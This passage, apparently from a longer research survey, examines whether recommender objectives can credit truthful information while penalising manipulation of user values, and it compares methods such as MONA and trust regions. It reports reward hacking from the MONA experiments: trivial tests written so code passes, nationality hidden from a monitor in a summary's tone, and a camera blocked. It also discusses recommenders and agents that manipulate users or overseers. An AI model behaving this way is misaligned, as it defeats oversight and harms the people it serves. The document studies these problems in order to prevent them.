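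If a designer marks all of the woman's preferences as delicate state, a recommender gets no credit for the effects of truthfully telling her that the pill is useless. For the objective to reward honest information, the preference node has to represent final preferences, or values.

Vassend proposes a rule for working out which parts of a person's preferences should survive new causal information. Once we take a variable's direct effects into account, no other variable should affect how much we value it, except possibly its own causes. Suppose a doctor is considering an antibiotic that may relieve symptoms but may also cause an adverse reaction. If we already know whether a patient will react, knowing whether she has a risk factor for the reaction doesn't change how good it is to give her the drug. The rule divides a person's utilities into local terms, so if doctors learn that reactions are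 rarer than they thought, they have to recalculate the value of giving the drug but not reconsider how bad a reaction is.

The terms that survive look like good candidates for the preference node, but which terms survive depends on the graph, and Vassend's rule requires the graph to include every shared effect of its variables. For example, someone may think the value of orange juice has nothing to do with her medication until she learns that taking them together has a nasty side effect.

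Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, describes an objection that applies to any such graph. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome a person values in itself. But how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and how much she minds cramp depends on how likely she thinks it is to make her drown.

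Suppose she rates a swim without cramp at 5 and drowning at −100, and thinks one cramp in ten ends in drowning. If she doesn't mind cramp otherwise, a swim with cramp is worth −10 to her. With a 20% chance of cramp, the swim is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. A designer might put "how much she minds cramp" in the preference node. If she then read that cramp almost never drowns anyone, the designer would record a change in her values, although only her belief about cramp had changed.

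Broome suggests replying that complete possible worlds could serve as outcomes. A complete world settles everything, including whether she drowns, so no belief about probabilities can affect how much she wants it. This may rescue final preferences in principle, but nobody can survey a user about complete worlds.

A designer could reply, more practically, that she only needs values that are independent of the beliefs a particular message changes, rather than of every belief. A report of local burglaries changes how likely a householder thinks a burglary is, but probably not what she thinks a burglary would do to her. Broome accepts that people can often draw a workable line of this kind in practical problems. The designer would have to draw it again for each kind of message, using her own judgement about which beliefs the message affects.

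### Preferences that fit several pairs of beliefs and desires

Suppose the designer settles on a list of outcomes, and the user has perfectly consistent preferences about everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy his axioms, only one set of probabilities can represent her beliefs. Her preferences also determine the utilities that represent her values, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

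One of Savage's axioms says, roughly, that a person ranks outcomes the same way whatever the state of the world. Without some such assumption, a change in someone's values can offset a change in her beliefs and leave her preferences the same. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend, where lemonade is better in hot weather. Suppose someone is indifferent between the two drinks. She may think hot and cold weather are equally likely and gain 2 units from having the right drink in either. Or she may think the chance of hot weather is 25%, and gain 4 units from lemonade if it is hot and 1.33 from cocoa if it is cold. In both cases, each kind of weather contributes 1 unit to the comparison. The householder's belief and value offset each other in the same way, because her value measures how bad one particular state is.

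Savage's remedy is to describe outcomes in more detail, so that "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" are different outcomes. But his theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, so the user would need preferences about an option that gives her "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids such impossible options. People have beliefs and desires about the same things, propositions such as "I have a swim", and the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how far preferences determine probability and desirability in this theory. If we set the desirability of a certain truth at 0, then for any proposition X with probability P and desirability D, another pair fits the same preferences:

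P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cD(X)) and D′(X) = D(X) / (1 + cD(X))

Here c can be any number that keeps 1 + cD(X) positive for every X. Suppose a woman cares only about whether her local clinic stays open, and somebody is also going to toss a fair coin. With c = 0.5, two descriptions of her fit:

| Proposition | Probability, first description | Desirability, first description | Probability, second description | Desirability, second description |
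|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic stays open | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| It stays open, or it closes and the coin lands heads | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| It stays open or closes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It closes, or it stays open and the coin lands heads | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.40 |
| It closes | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both descriptions give the same ranking of the five propositions, and of any others. In the first, she thinks the clinic is as likely to close as to stay open. In the second, she thinks it is three times as likely to stay open, and she dreads its closure more. By varying c between −1 and 1, we can give the clinic any chance of survival between 0 and 1. This generalizes because, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory*, two different probability functions over infinitely many propositions must disagree about which of some pair of propositions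 is more likely. In Jeffrey's theory, then, a person's preferences may not even show which of two things she thinks is more likely.

The sceptic argues that preferences are the only basis for ascribing beliefs and values, that many pairs of beliefs and values fit the same preferences, and that therefore no pair is the true one. Decision theorists can resist the second premise. Broome notes that the probabilities become unique if a person's desirabilities are unbounded above and below, because c, the parameter that lets probabilities differ between pairs, must then be 0. But Broome finds Jeffrey's condition for such preferences "intuitively opaque", so it would be hard to tell whether a real person met it. Another way to resist the premise is to add preferences over conditional prospects, such as "the clinic stays open if the levy passes".

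The first premise is easier to reject. A woman who thinks the clinic has a 50% chance of staying open and one who thinks it has a 75% chance will give different answers if asked, and the second will be more surprised if it closes. Neither an answer nor surprise is a preference. Bolker's result therefore shows that preferences alone can't define the split between belief and value. That is a problem for anyone who hoped to infer the split from behaviour, but the split could still be real.

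### Wanting something as believing it good

Someone can accept that beliefs are real and still deny that values are separate from them. On one view, wanting something is the same as believing that it would be good. If so, every change of value is a change of belief, and the designer has no separate preference variable to mark.

The philosopher David Lewis argued against this view in 1988. Let A be "the clinic stays open" and G be "it would be good if the clinic stayed open". His argument needs three premises:

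1. How much she wants A, on a scale from 0 to 1, always equals how strongly she believes G.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much she wants A. This holds in Jeffrey's theory because the desirability of A is already an average over the ways A could be true.
3. She can learn any proposition, and she then rules out whatever it excludes and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

Suppose she gives A and G a probability of 0.5 each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. A reliable friend tells her that at least one of A and G is true. The three remaining combinations now each have a probability of 1/3. She believes G to degree 2/3, so by the first premise she wants the clinic to stay open to degree 2/3. If she then learned that it would stay open, only two combinations would remain, and her belief in G would fall to 1/2.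 By the first premise her desire would fall too, which contradicts the second premise.

Lewis's conclusion that desire is not belief would suit a designer who wants a separate node for values, but two replies weaken his argument. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek objected in 1997 that the second premise depends on Jeffrey's theory, and that the argument fails in causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Broome, defending Jeffrey's theory, argues that even if it gives bad advice about what to do, it can still describe how good it would be if something were true. This limits the objection, because wanting the clinic to stay open seems to be an attitude of that kind.

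Richard Bradley and Christian List (2009) give the stronger reply. They argue that the second premise is plausible only if A is not evidence about G. In the example, the friend's statement makes A evidence about G. Once the woman knows that at least one of the two is true, learning A makes G less likely, so it is reasonable for her to want the clinic to be open less strongly than before. The view that desires are beliefs about what is good therefore survives Lewis's argument, at least in this form.

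If this view is correct, a designer could still mark beliefs about what is good as delicate and leave other beliefs alone. She would have to separate propositions that evaluate from those that only describe, but some, such as "The clinic is failing its patients", do both.

If belief and desire are separate, we still need an account of how each one changes. Bradley has modelled both kinds of change within Jeffrey's theory. In a belief-driven change, the probabilities of some possibilities shift, while the desirability of each fully described possibility stays the same. In a desire-driven change, a person's attitude to some possibility shifts and spreads to everything that involves it. The swimmer who rated her swim at 2 can come to rate it at 3.5 in either way:

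- Her estimate of the chance of cramp falls from 20% to 10%, so the swim is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5.
- She comes to rate a swim with cramp at −2.5 instead of −10, so the swim is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 3.5.

The second change looks desire-driven, but it could also come from a change in belief. She would rate a swim with cramp at −2.5 if she had learned that only one cramp in forty ends in drowning, since 0.025 × −100 = −2.5. Described in that much detail, the change is belief-driven. The economist Gary Becker hoped to explain changes in behaviour without appealing to changes in taste. Bradley's models give the consequences of a change once someone has specified which attitudes changed, so they can't help a designer find out which ones did.

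### Interventions that change several things at once

Even if values exist, the arrows into and out of them may not have a clear meaning. On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if some way of changing X would change Y, and only through X. An arrow from value to purchase therefore means that changing how much the householder minds burglary, and nothing else that affects purchases, would change how often she buys.

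Psychologists have no such intervention, according to *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (Eronen, 2018). Eronen argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be fat-handed, meaning that they change other relevant variables as well as their target, and soft, meaning that they leave the target's usual causes in place. In the 2020 journal version, Eronen adds that measurement problems make it hard to find out which variables an intervention changed, and that findings about populations do not establish causal relationships within individuals, which a personalised recommender needs.

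A perfectly targeted intervention would raise a different problem. *Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman, 2018) discusses the philosopher John Campbell's worry about "surgical" interventions on mental states. Setting a desire surgically would require disconnecting it from all its usual causes, including the person's reasons for it. A desire cut off from those reasons might not behave like the person's normal desires.

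The target may also not be a single variable. Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. One kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and another, HDL, prevents it, but researchers think total cholesterol is the cause. Total cholesterol is at a medium level if one of the two is high and the other low. If a drug produces that level by raising HDL and lowering LDL, the probability of heart disease is 0.1. If another drug does the reverse, the probability is 0.8. The rate in the untreated population is about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to "medium" may help or harm. A randomised trial of either drug would produce one definite figure, but it would not reveal that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given a different one. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* notes that the ambiguity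 would remain even without confounding or random error.

A householder's aversion to burglary may be a total of this sort, combining fear of intruders with attachment to her possessions. A message that raised her fear might lead her to buy an alarm, while one that raised her attachment by the same amount might lead her to buy insurance instead.

*Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) argues that many psychological concepts have this defect. Patients who report "impaired concentration" may mean that their mind goes blank, that intrusive thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off topic. These states probably have different causes and effects, so a questionnaire that treats them as one variable may be measuring something that doesn't exist. Psychologists often use factor analysis to decide how many hidden variables lie behind a set of answers, but Eronen points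 out that different causal structures can explain the same answers equally well. One general factor can explain why people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, but so can several abilities that strengthen each other as a child develops.

The sceptic argues that an arrow has a clear meaning only if someone could change its source alone, that nobody can do this to a value, and that "value" may not refer to a single thing. There are good replies to each part.

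Fat-handed interventions are common in biology too. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (2024) gives the example of CRISPR gene editing, which often alters genes the experimenter did not target, and develops methods for learning causal graphs despite such errors. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives conditions under which interventions that hit a group of hidden variables at once are still informative. For a group of two, such as belief and value, researchers would need at least two or three sufficiently different interventions that hit exactly that group. They would then recover the pair, but not necessarily which part was belief. The method also assumes they already know the causal graph.

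Robins and colleagues reject the assumption that a mediator needs well-defined interventions of its own. Their method of splitting a treatment into components refers only to what an experimenter does, so it would make sense even if "value" had no clear meaning. But if the designer used this method, her graph would contain parts of messages instead of a preference node, and she would have to decide which parts count as manipulation.

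Spirtes and Scheines themselves give the most useful reply to the claim that "value" isn't one thing. They show that ambiguity is sometimes harmless and that data can show when it is. In their second example, a medium level of total cholesterol gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease, whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Each kind also causes a separate illness. If knowing who has these illnesses doesn't help predict heart disease among people with the same total cholesterol, researchers have evidence that only the total matters for heart disease.

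A designer could do something similar with burglaries. Fear might show up as bad sleep, and attachment to possessions as a detailed home inventory. If neither helped to predict purchases among householders who disliked burglary equally, she could treat their total dislike of burglary as one variable when predicting purchases. The test covers only components of that dislike that leave some trace. Spirtes and Scheines also point out that a variable can have a determinate effect on one outcome and not on another, so the same total might not predict how a householder votes on police funding.

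### Three views of the split

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what the preference node represents.

On one view, a person has definite beliefs and values, and the difficulties in the last few sections are in finding out what they are. The best evidence for this view is that people reveal their beliefs outside their choices, through what they say and what surprises them. Its weakness is that the split between belief and value can change with the level of detail, as it did for the swimmer.

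On another view, the split is a modelling convention, which we should judge by how well it predicts. Eronen's *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* gives this view some support. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Eronen treats beliefs and desires as real causes of behaviour that need not be states of the brain. We ascribe them to people to make sense of what they do. If that is all there is to having a belief, two ascriptions that explain everything equally well may be equally correct. This is a problem for a designer, because equally predictive conventions can give very different credit, as they did for the burglary message.

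On a third view, calling something a change of value expresses a moral judgement that the influence was illegitimate. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' account fairly well, since their definition of delicate state mentions neither belief nor value, and political beliefs are one of their main examples. But the view goes too far if it says that the distinction between belief and value is always moral. We can see that the woman with the headache changed her mind about a pill without making a moral judgement. More plausibly, the moral judgement lies in deciding which changes to mark as delicate.

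### A conversion, a photograph and a taste for jazz

A man who eats pork reads an argument that he would object if farmers kept dogs the way they keep pigs, and that he can't name a relevant difference between the two animals. He stops eating pork, though he already knew how farmers keep pigs.

He has learned no new fact about farms, so on the hidden-fact view his values seem to have changed. But if wanting something is believing it good, he has acquired a new belief, that the suffering of pigs matters. No observation of him could settle which description is right, because the disagreement is about what wanting is. If the choice is treated as a convention, either description will do, since both predict that he will also give up bacon. The moral view comes closest to how people would probably react. He considered reasons and could have rejected them, so most people would call the influence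 legitimate without first deciding whether it changed a belief or a value. Krueger and colleagues gave the same reason for not blocking every change in what people want. But if the designer classified the change as one of value, an objective that marks values as delicate would give a recommender no credit for showing him the argument.

The hidden-fact view does better if the argument rests on a factual claim, for example that pigs feel more pain than dogs. An experimenter could tell him that the claim is false and see whether he goes back to eating pork. If he does, he had stopped because of the belief.

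The charity appeal is harder to classify. A woman who knows that a famine is killing thousands of people has given nothing. She then sees photographs of a starving child and gives $50. When asked, she gives the same estimate of the number of deaths as before, so her factual beliefs about the scale of the famine seem not to have changed. If she gives nothing to a similar appeal a month later, it is hard to say that her values have changed either. The photographs may have made her attend to something she already believed and cared about.

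A modeller can add a variable for attention, but the designer must then decide whether attention is delicate state. Two people could agree on everything that happened in the woman's mind and still disagree about this. One might say that the photographs helped her respond properly to a fact she had been ignoring, and the other that they hurried her into giving before she could compare charities. Asking her later whether she is glad she gave would provide relevant evidence about whether she approves of the influence, but not about whether it changed a belief or a value.

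Taste in music causes the most trouble for the hidden-fact view. A listener finds jazz dull, but comes to love it after a recommender plays it to her for months. Suppose her taste really changed, rather than that she discovered a taste she already had. If she listens to music for enjoyment, her preference for jazz is instrumental. She wanted enjoyment before and still does, but the recommender has changed which music gives it to her. Her final values are the same, so an objective that protects only final values would give the recommender full credit for changing her taste. Farquhar and colleagues designed their objective to prevent this.

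If the preference node includes instrumental preferences, the objective gives no credit for telling someone that a pill doesn't work. If it includes only final preferences, a recommender can earn credit by changing what people like. The designer can choose a level in between, for example by including tastes in music but not opinions about medicines. That choice doesn't follow from any theory of belief and desire. She makes it because she thinks a platform should be rewarded for correcting people's mistakes but not for changing their tastes.

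That judgement also depends on who is doing the influencing and why. Few people would object to a music teacher who spent months getting a pupil to love jazz, but more would object to a platform that cultivated the same taste because jazz was cheaper to license. The change in the listener could be identical in both cases, so no variable describing only the listener could distinguish them. A designer who agreed with both reactions would need a graph that also represented how the influence worked and what it was for.

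## Objectives that try to do without a learned split

If a designer can't learn how much of a message's effect came through belief and how much through value, she could guess the split or choose an objective whose score doesn't depend on it. Overestimating the share that came through belief does a different kind of damage from underestimating it, and most of the alternative objectives accept one kind to avoid the other.

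### What a wrong guess costs

In the burglary example, a message raises the householder's purchase rate from 0.27 to 0.73, and the designer wants to credit only the part of the increase that came through belief. Making the purchase easier instead scores 0.50.

Suppose the message was a photograph that doubled how much she minds a burglary, and the designer classified this as a change in belief. The photograph scores 0.73 when it should score 0.27, so the recommender sends it. The recommender's incentive to manipulate her is as strong as under ordinary training, because the designer cut the path through one variable and the photograph affected her through another.

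If the message were a true report that burglaries had doubled, and the designer classified the change as a change in value, the report would score 0.27, the same as silence. The recommender would simplify the purchase and have no incentive to warn anyone.

A platform would probably notice the lost warnings sooner, since they show up as missing sales. Successful manipulation looks like good business.

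### Cutting every path through the mind

The simplest way to avoid the guess is to mark everything in the person's mind, including beliefs, values, mood and attention, as delicate state. The photograph and the report then both score 0.27, and the recommender makes the purchase easier instead.

The designer still has to decide which effects on the user's mind to cut from the objective. Before a user clicks on a cooking post, she has to notice it and expect to enjoy it, and both are changes in her mind. If the designer cuts those paths too, no recommendation can increase the reward, so the objective doesn't favor good posts over bad ones. The designer must therefore keep the user's response to an offer and cut the lasting change. That was easy when the weekend offer came after a week of posts, but one message can contain both the news that a new kind of lock exists and an argument that the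 user needs it.

This objective gives a system no credit for informing people. A shop might accept that, but a tutoring system or a medical helpline exists to change what people believe, and the objective would give it no reason to tell them anything. The objective also does not penalise false statements.

### Freezing or simulating a person's preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's baselines take preferences from a starting point or from a simulation of what would have happened under a trusted policy. A designer who fills in the whole ranking of options this way doesn't have to separate belief from value. But the objective then uses the preferences the householder had before the report, so the true warning again gets no credit. Freezing only her values would restore that credit, but it would require separating them from her beliefs.

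Freezing preferences also preserves any flaws they had at the start. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the designers learn his preferences, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them.

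Frozen preferences can even lead a system to change the person. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one. The policy that scores best by his initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep him one, although he would then hate it and rate every step at −10. The assistant has no instrumental control incentive on his preferences, since changing them doesn't raise its score. But every optimal policy changes them, which is what Carroll, Foote and colleagues mean by an incentive to influence.

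Simulating the preferences a person would have developed without the system avoids some of this rigidity, since Charlie could come to question his habits in the simulation. But the designer then has to model how preferences develop and decide what "without the system" means, since someone without this recommender might read a newspaper or use a competitor's recommender. Even with a perfect simulation, the system gets no credit for helping Charlie change sooner than he would have alone.

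### Trust regions around natural shifts

A softer approach, which Carroll and colleagues simulated in 2022, lets preferences move but penalises the recommender for moving them far from a course the designer trusts. They wrote that "natural" shifts would ideally be those of an omniscient user with full control over how her preferences evolve. No platform can observe such a user, so they used the shifts that a random recommender would cause. They acknowledge that this set of safe shifts is incomplete, so the method also penalises some harmless ones.

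Their objective adds up the value of the recommended items, with equal weights, under the user's actual preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. Measured by the last of these, the ordinary long-run recommender scored −1.09 and the penalised one 4.57. Their totals were 6.33 and 16.05. The higher total mainly shows that the training worked, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. A more useful result is that a recommender trained only on the learned model of users scored 15.52 with the true simulated users, so errors in the model reduced its score only slightly.

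The method does not need the split and cannot use one. If we average the householder's purchase rates in the same way, and assume that her preferences would not have changed on their own, any message that raises her rate to 0.73 scores (0.73 + 0.27 + 0.27) / 3 = 0.42. The true report gets about a third of the credit it deserves, and the photograph gets the same credit although it deserves none. A score of 0.42 is below the 0.50 for an easier purchase, but a photograph vivid enough to raise her rate to 0.99 would score 0.51 and win. Heavier penalties would prevent this but would also take more credit from the report.

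### Cutting by time step

The proposals above all require some account of a person's preferences. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) requires less because it splits effects by when they occur. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward but do something its designers did not want.

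A MONA agent learns to choose each action for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval score, whereas an ordinary agent learns to choose it for its immediate and later reward. The overseer scores each action by estimating how useful it will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it led to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

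The researchers prove that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the current step's state, reward and approval, but on no later state or reward. An ordinary agent also has one on later states and rewards. Suppose a recommender picks a feed each week and collects the clicks a week later. Under MONA, it would gain nothing from cultivating a taste in its users, so the designer could leave the preference node out of the causal graph. She would still need to know that the clicks come after the feed and that the approval doesn't depend on them, but her engineers control both when they build the training procedure.

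#### The experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, and gave both methods the same rewards at each step:

- **Writing code.** A language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the code easy to pass. It earned a higher reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. They ran each method ten times.
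- **Judging loans.** The same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from its own rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never objected. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's did not.
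- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a small grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes its figures for a neural-network version of the box task from data that the MONA team released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. These figures confirm what the team reported but do not come from a new training run.

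In all three settings, the researchers had set up the task so that a multi-step trick would earn reward. The experiments therefore show that MONA removes this kind of incentive when it exists, but not how often it exists elsewhere. None of the experiments involved changing a person's preferences. Heath lists recommenders that gradually shift their users' preferences as a future test, and expects the main difficulty to be designing an approval score that captures "genuine user value".

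#### Where the approval comes from

For the box task, the original researchers computed approval from a policy that already behaved well. Heath instead trained simple classifiers to provide approval by predicting whether an action would lead to intended or unwanted behaviour. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Most of the runs used a single random seed, and the longest had about 3,000 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

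The approval must also not depend on outcomes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a version of the loan task in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the result counted as approval for the first step. The agent again learned to hide a hint about nationality in its summary, because the frozen copy responded to it. A platform that approved feeds based on how long similar users stayed would probably likewise bring back the incentive to cultivate users' tastes.

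MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers give the example of move 37 in one of the Go program AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol, a move that experts first took for a mistake. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

#### Influence within a step

If the householder sees a message and buys protection in the same step, MONA does not help, because the purchase counts as immediate reward and the photograph scores 0.73. The designer can make sending the message and buying protection separate steps. The reward for the message is then only the overseer's estimate of its value, and she has to judge whether it informs people or appeals to their feelings. This judgment requires the same split, although she can make it one message at a time from the content, without learning any arrows in the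 causal graph.

The message can also influence the overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval within a step, for example by making the overseer expect good results. They focus on the overseer's beliefs, but the theorem does not protect her values. A photograph that makes householders mind burglaries more may have the same effect on an overseer who looks at it before scoring it, and she may then approve of it because she now shares that concern. To prevent this, the designer would need the score she would have given with her earlier values, which is the original problem applied to the overseer.

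The risk is greatest when the user is also the overseer, as when a chatbot's users rate its replies. An overseer who rates a plain description of the message is safer, but somebody has to write the description and decide what to leave out. A message can't permanently change the values of a fixed AI model used as the overseer, but it could still be worded to get the model's approval.

Suppose the photograph leaves a human overseer permanently more worried, so she approves of later messages more easily. The MONA agent gets no credit for this, because later approvals do not count towards the earlier action. This protection could fail if something outside the training objective rewards long-run success, as the copying step did in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender.

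### Asking people which changes they want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to frozen preferences, penalties for unnatural shifts and path-specific objectives because all three ignore whether users welcome a change in their preferences. "Causal analysis alone won't cut it," they write. They want recommenders to learn meta-preferences, which are users' preferences about their own preferences.

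People can enjoy a film or dislike exercise and wish they didn't. If someone who dislikes mushrooms wants to like them, a recommender that gradually changed his taste would be helping him, but a trust region would count the change as a deviation. People also care how their preferences change, and may welcome a change that comes from learning something but object to the same change if a company engineered it.

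Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. If they are right, meta-preferences could be easier to learn in one respect, because a designer could ask about them once, before the recommender has had much influence, and rely on the answers for some time. They cite philosophical work for the stability claim but no measurements.

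In other respects, meta-preferences are harder. A platform can check a preference for jazz against what someone plays, but a wish to like jazz may not show in her behaviour. A meta-preference can also be instrumental, as when someone wants to enjoy running only because she thinks running will protect her heart.

Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before making a recommendation that would change someone, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. The designer would need to know the split to ask about it directly, as in "This message will make you mind burglaries more. Do you want to see it?" She could instead ask about behaviour: "People like you buy protection 27% of the time, and 73% of the time after seeing this. Do you want to see it?" An ordinary experiment supplies those two figures, so this version needs no graph of the mind.

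The householder would then have to judge for herself which kinds of message have that effect, and her answer would depend on how the platform described it. The warning might weaken a truthful report as well as the photograph. Ashton and Franklin concede that consent would make manipulation harder but not impossible, because a recommender could try to change the meta-preferences. The designer would have to mark those as delicate too, and then ask what people want their meta-preferences to be.

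### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask what a system should optimise when it can change its user. In their model, a person's cognitive state covers everything that affects how she evaluates what the system does, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another. They assume the designer already knows all the reward functions and how people move between states.

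Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state he rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. The eight objectives differ in whose ratings count:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What happens to Bob, starting in his natural state |
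|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His at each moment | The system exposes him if it plans three or more steps ahead |
| Final | His at the end | The system exposes him |
| Initial | His at the start | The system leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | The system leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | His at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system leaves him alone |
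| Myopic | His now, for the next step only | The system leaves him alone |
| Privileged | Those of whichever Bob the designer names | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous improvement | All the ratings he could come to have, none of which may be worse off than with no system | The system leaves him alone |

Over three steps, exposure earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by Bob's ratings at each moment, while leaving him alone earns 30. The researchers prove more generally that a system that plans far enough ahead will change someone if doing so raises the long-run average of her ratings at each moment. A short horizon doesn't guarantee that a system avoids manipulation either, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

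Five of the objectives protect Bob, but the researchers' second example, Diana, weakens the case for choosing one of them. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. When tired, she rates a nudge to exercise at −100, and once a nudge has energised her, she rates nudges at 100. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so the five objectives that protect Bob leave Diana on the couch, and the two that expose him get her moving. Many people would want Bob left alone and Diana nudged, and no rule that uses only the numbers can do both.

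They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They argue that the difficulty must lie in the choice of objective, because they assumed away the problem of learning how people change. This is a strong argument against expecting better data to solve the problem, but a weaker one against adding variables to the model, such as whether the system deceived the person. The researchers accept that a fuller description could distinguish Bob from Diana, but they doubt that anyone could include everything relevant.

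Their model does not separate beliefs from preferences, because its cognitive states include both. The researchers are dissatisfied with this because they think a change in beliefs about the world should generally not count as a change in the reward function. They suggest that a designer could score events as the person would judge them if her beliefs were correct.

This works surprisingly well for the householder. Suppose she values avoiding each percentage point of burglary risk at $20, and the true risk is 20%, twice what she thinks. Protection is then worth $400 to her and costs $300, so each sale caused by a true report earns credit. If the true risk is 10%, as she already thinks, protection is worth only $200 to her, so each sale caused by the photograph counts as a loss.

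The designer doesn't need to know how either message worked, but she does need to know the true risk and how much the householder minded burglaries at the start, which purchases alone don't show. If the householder already thought the risk was 20% and minded a burglary at 10, protection was never worth $300 to her. If the true risk is 20% and she minds a burglary at 20, the photograph gets as much credit as the report, because it frightens her into buying something that is good for her.

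### Scoring by the worst graph

A cautious designer could accept that she has only an identified set of graphs and give each action its lowest score across that set. This rule is cautious about which graph is true, much as unambiguous improvement is cautious about which ratings a person could come to have.

In the householder's range of 0.27 to 0.73, the worst case is 0.27, where the message worked entirely through value, and that equals the score for sending nothing. The same is true of every message that raises purchases, however strong or truthful, because the data can never rule out that it worked entirely through value. Like marking the whole mind as delicate, worst-case scoring therefore removes the incentive to manipulate but also gives no credit for informing.

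It penalizes good news more heavily. Suppose a true report that burglaries have halved lowers her purchase rate to 0.12. The report scores 0.12 if it worked through belief and 0.27 if it worked through value. The worst case is 0.12, so the recommender has a reason to withhold the report. Marking the whole mind as delicate would score it at 0.27 and leave the recommender indifferent.

If the designer also allows for messages that lower belief while raising value, the worst-case score falls to about 0.05. This is far below the score for silence, so the recommender should never send a message that might affect the householder's mind.

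The designer could instead choose the action whose maximum regret is smallest, where regret is what she loses by not having picked the best action. With the range from 0.27 to 0.73, she could lose 0.23 by sending the message if it worked through value, and 0.23 by choosing the easier purchase if the message would have worked through belief, so the two actions tie in this example.

| Proposal | What the designer still has to know | What she gives up |
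|---|---|---|
| Mark the whole mind as delicate | Where responding to an offer ends and changing one's mind begins | All credit for informing |
| Freeze preferences | The person's full preferences before the system affects them | Credit for informing and for any later change of mind |
| Simulate preferences without the system | How preferences develop, and what "without the system" means | Credit for any improvement the system itself brings about |
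| Trust region | The same, plus how heavily to penalise each deviation | Part of the credit for informing, and part of the protection against manipulation |
| MONA | How long a step should be, and which actions deserve approval before their results are known | Good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand |
| Consent based on meta-preferences | How each recommendation would change behaviour, and which changes people want | Changes that people can't judge in advance |
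| Score by correct beliefs | The facts, and how much the person minded each outcome at the start | Protection against manipulation that happens to lead to good choices |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every rating the person could come to have | Any influence that some version of her would reject |
| Worst graph | The identified set | All credit for informing, unless something narrows the set |

Worst-case scoring becomes more useful when the designer can rule out part of the identified set. Her earlier judgement that at least 80% of the burglary report's effect came through belief gives the report a worst case of 0.62, so the recommender sends it instead of making the purchase easier. She would not make that judgement about the photograph, so its worst case stays at 0.27. The rule then does what she wanted, but all the information that distinguishes the report from the photograph comes from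 her reading of them.
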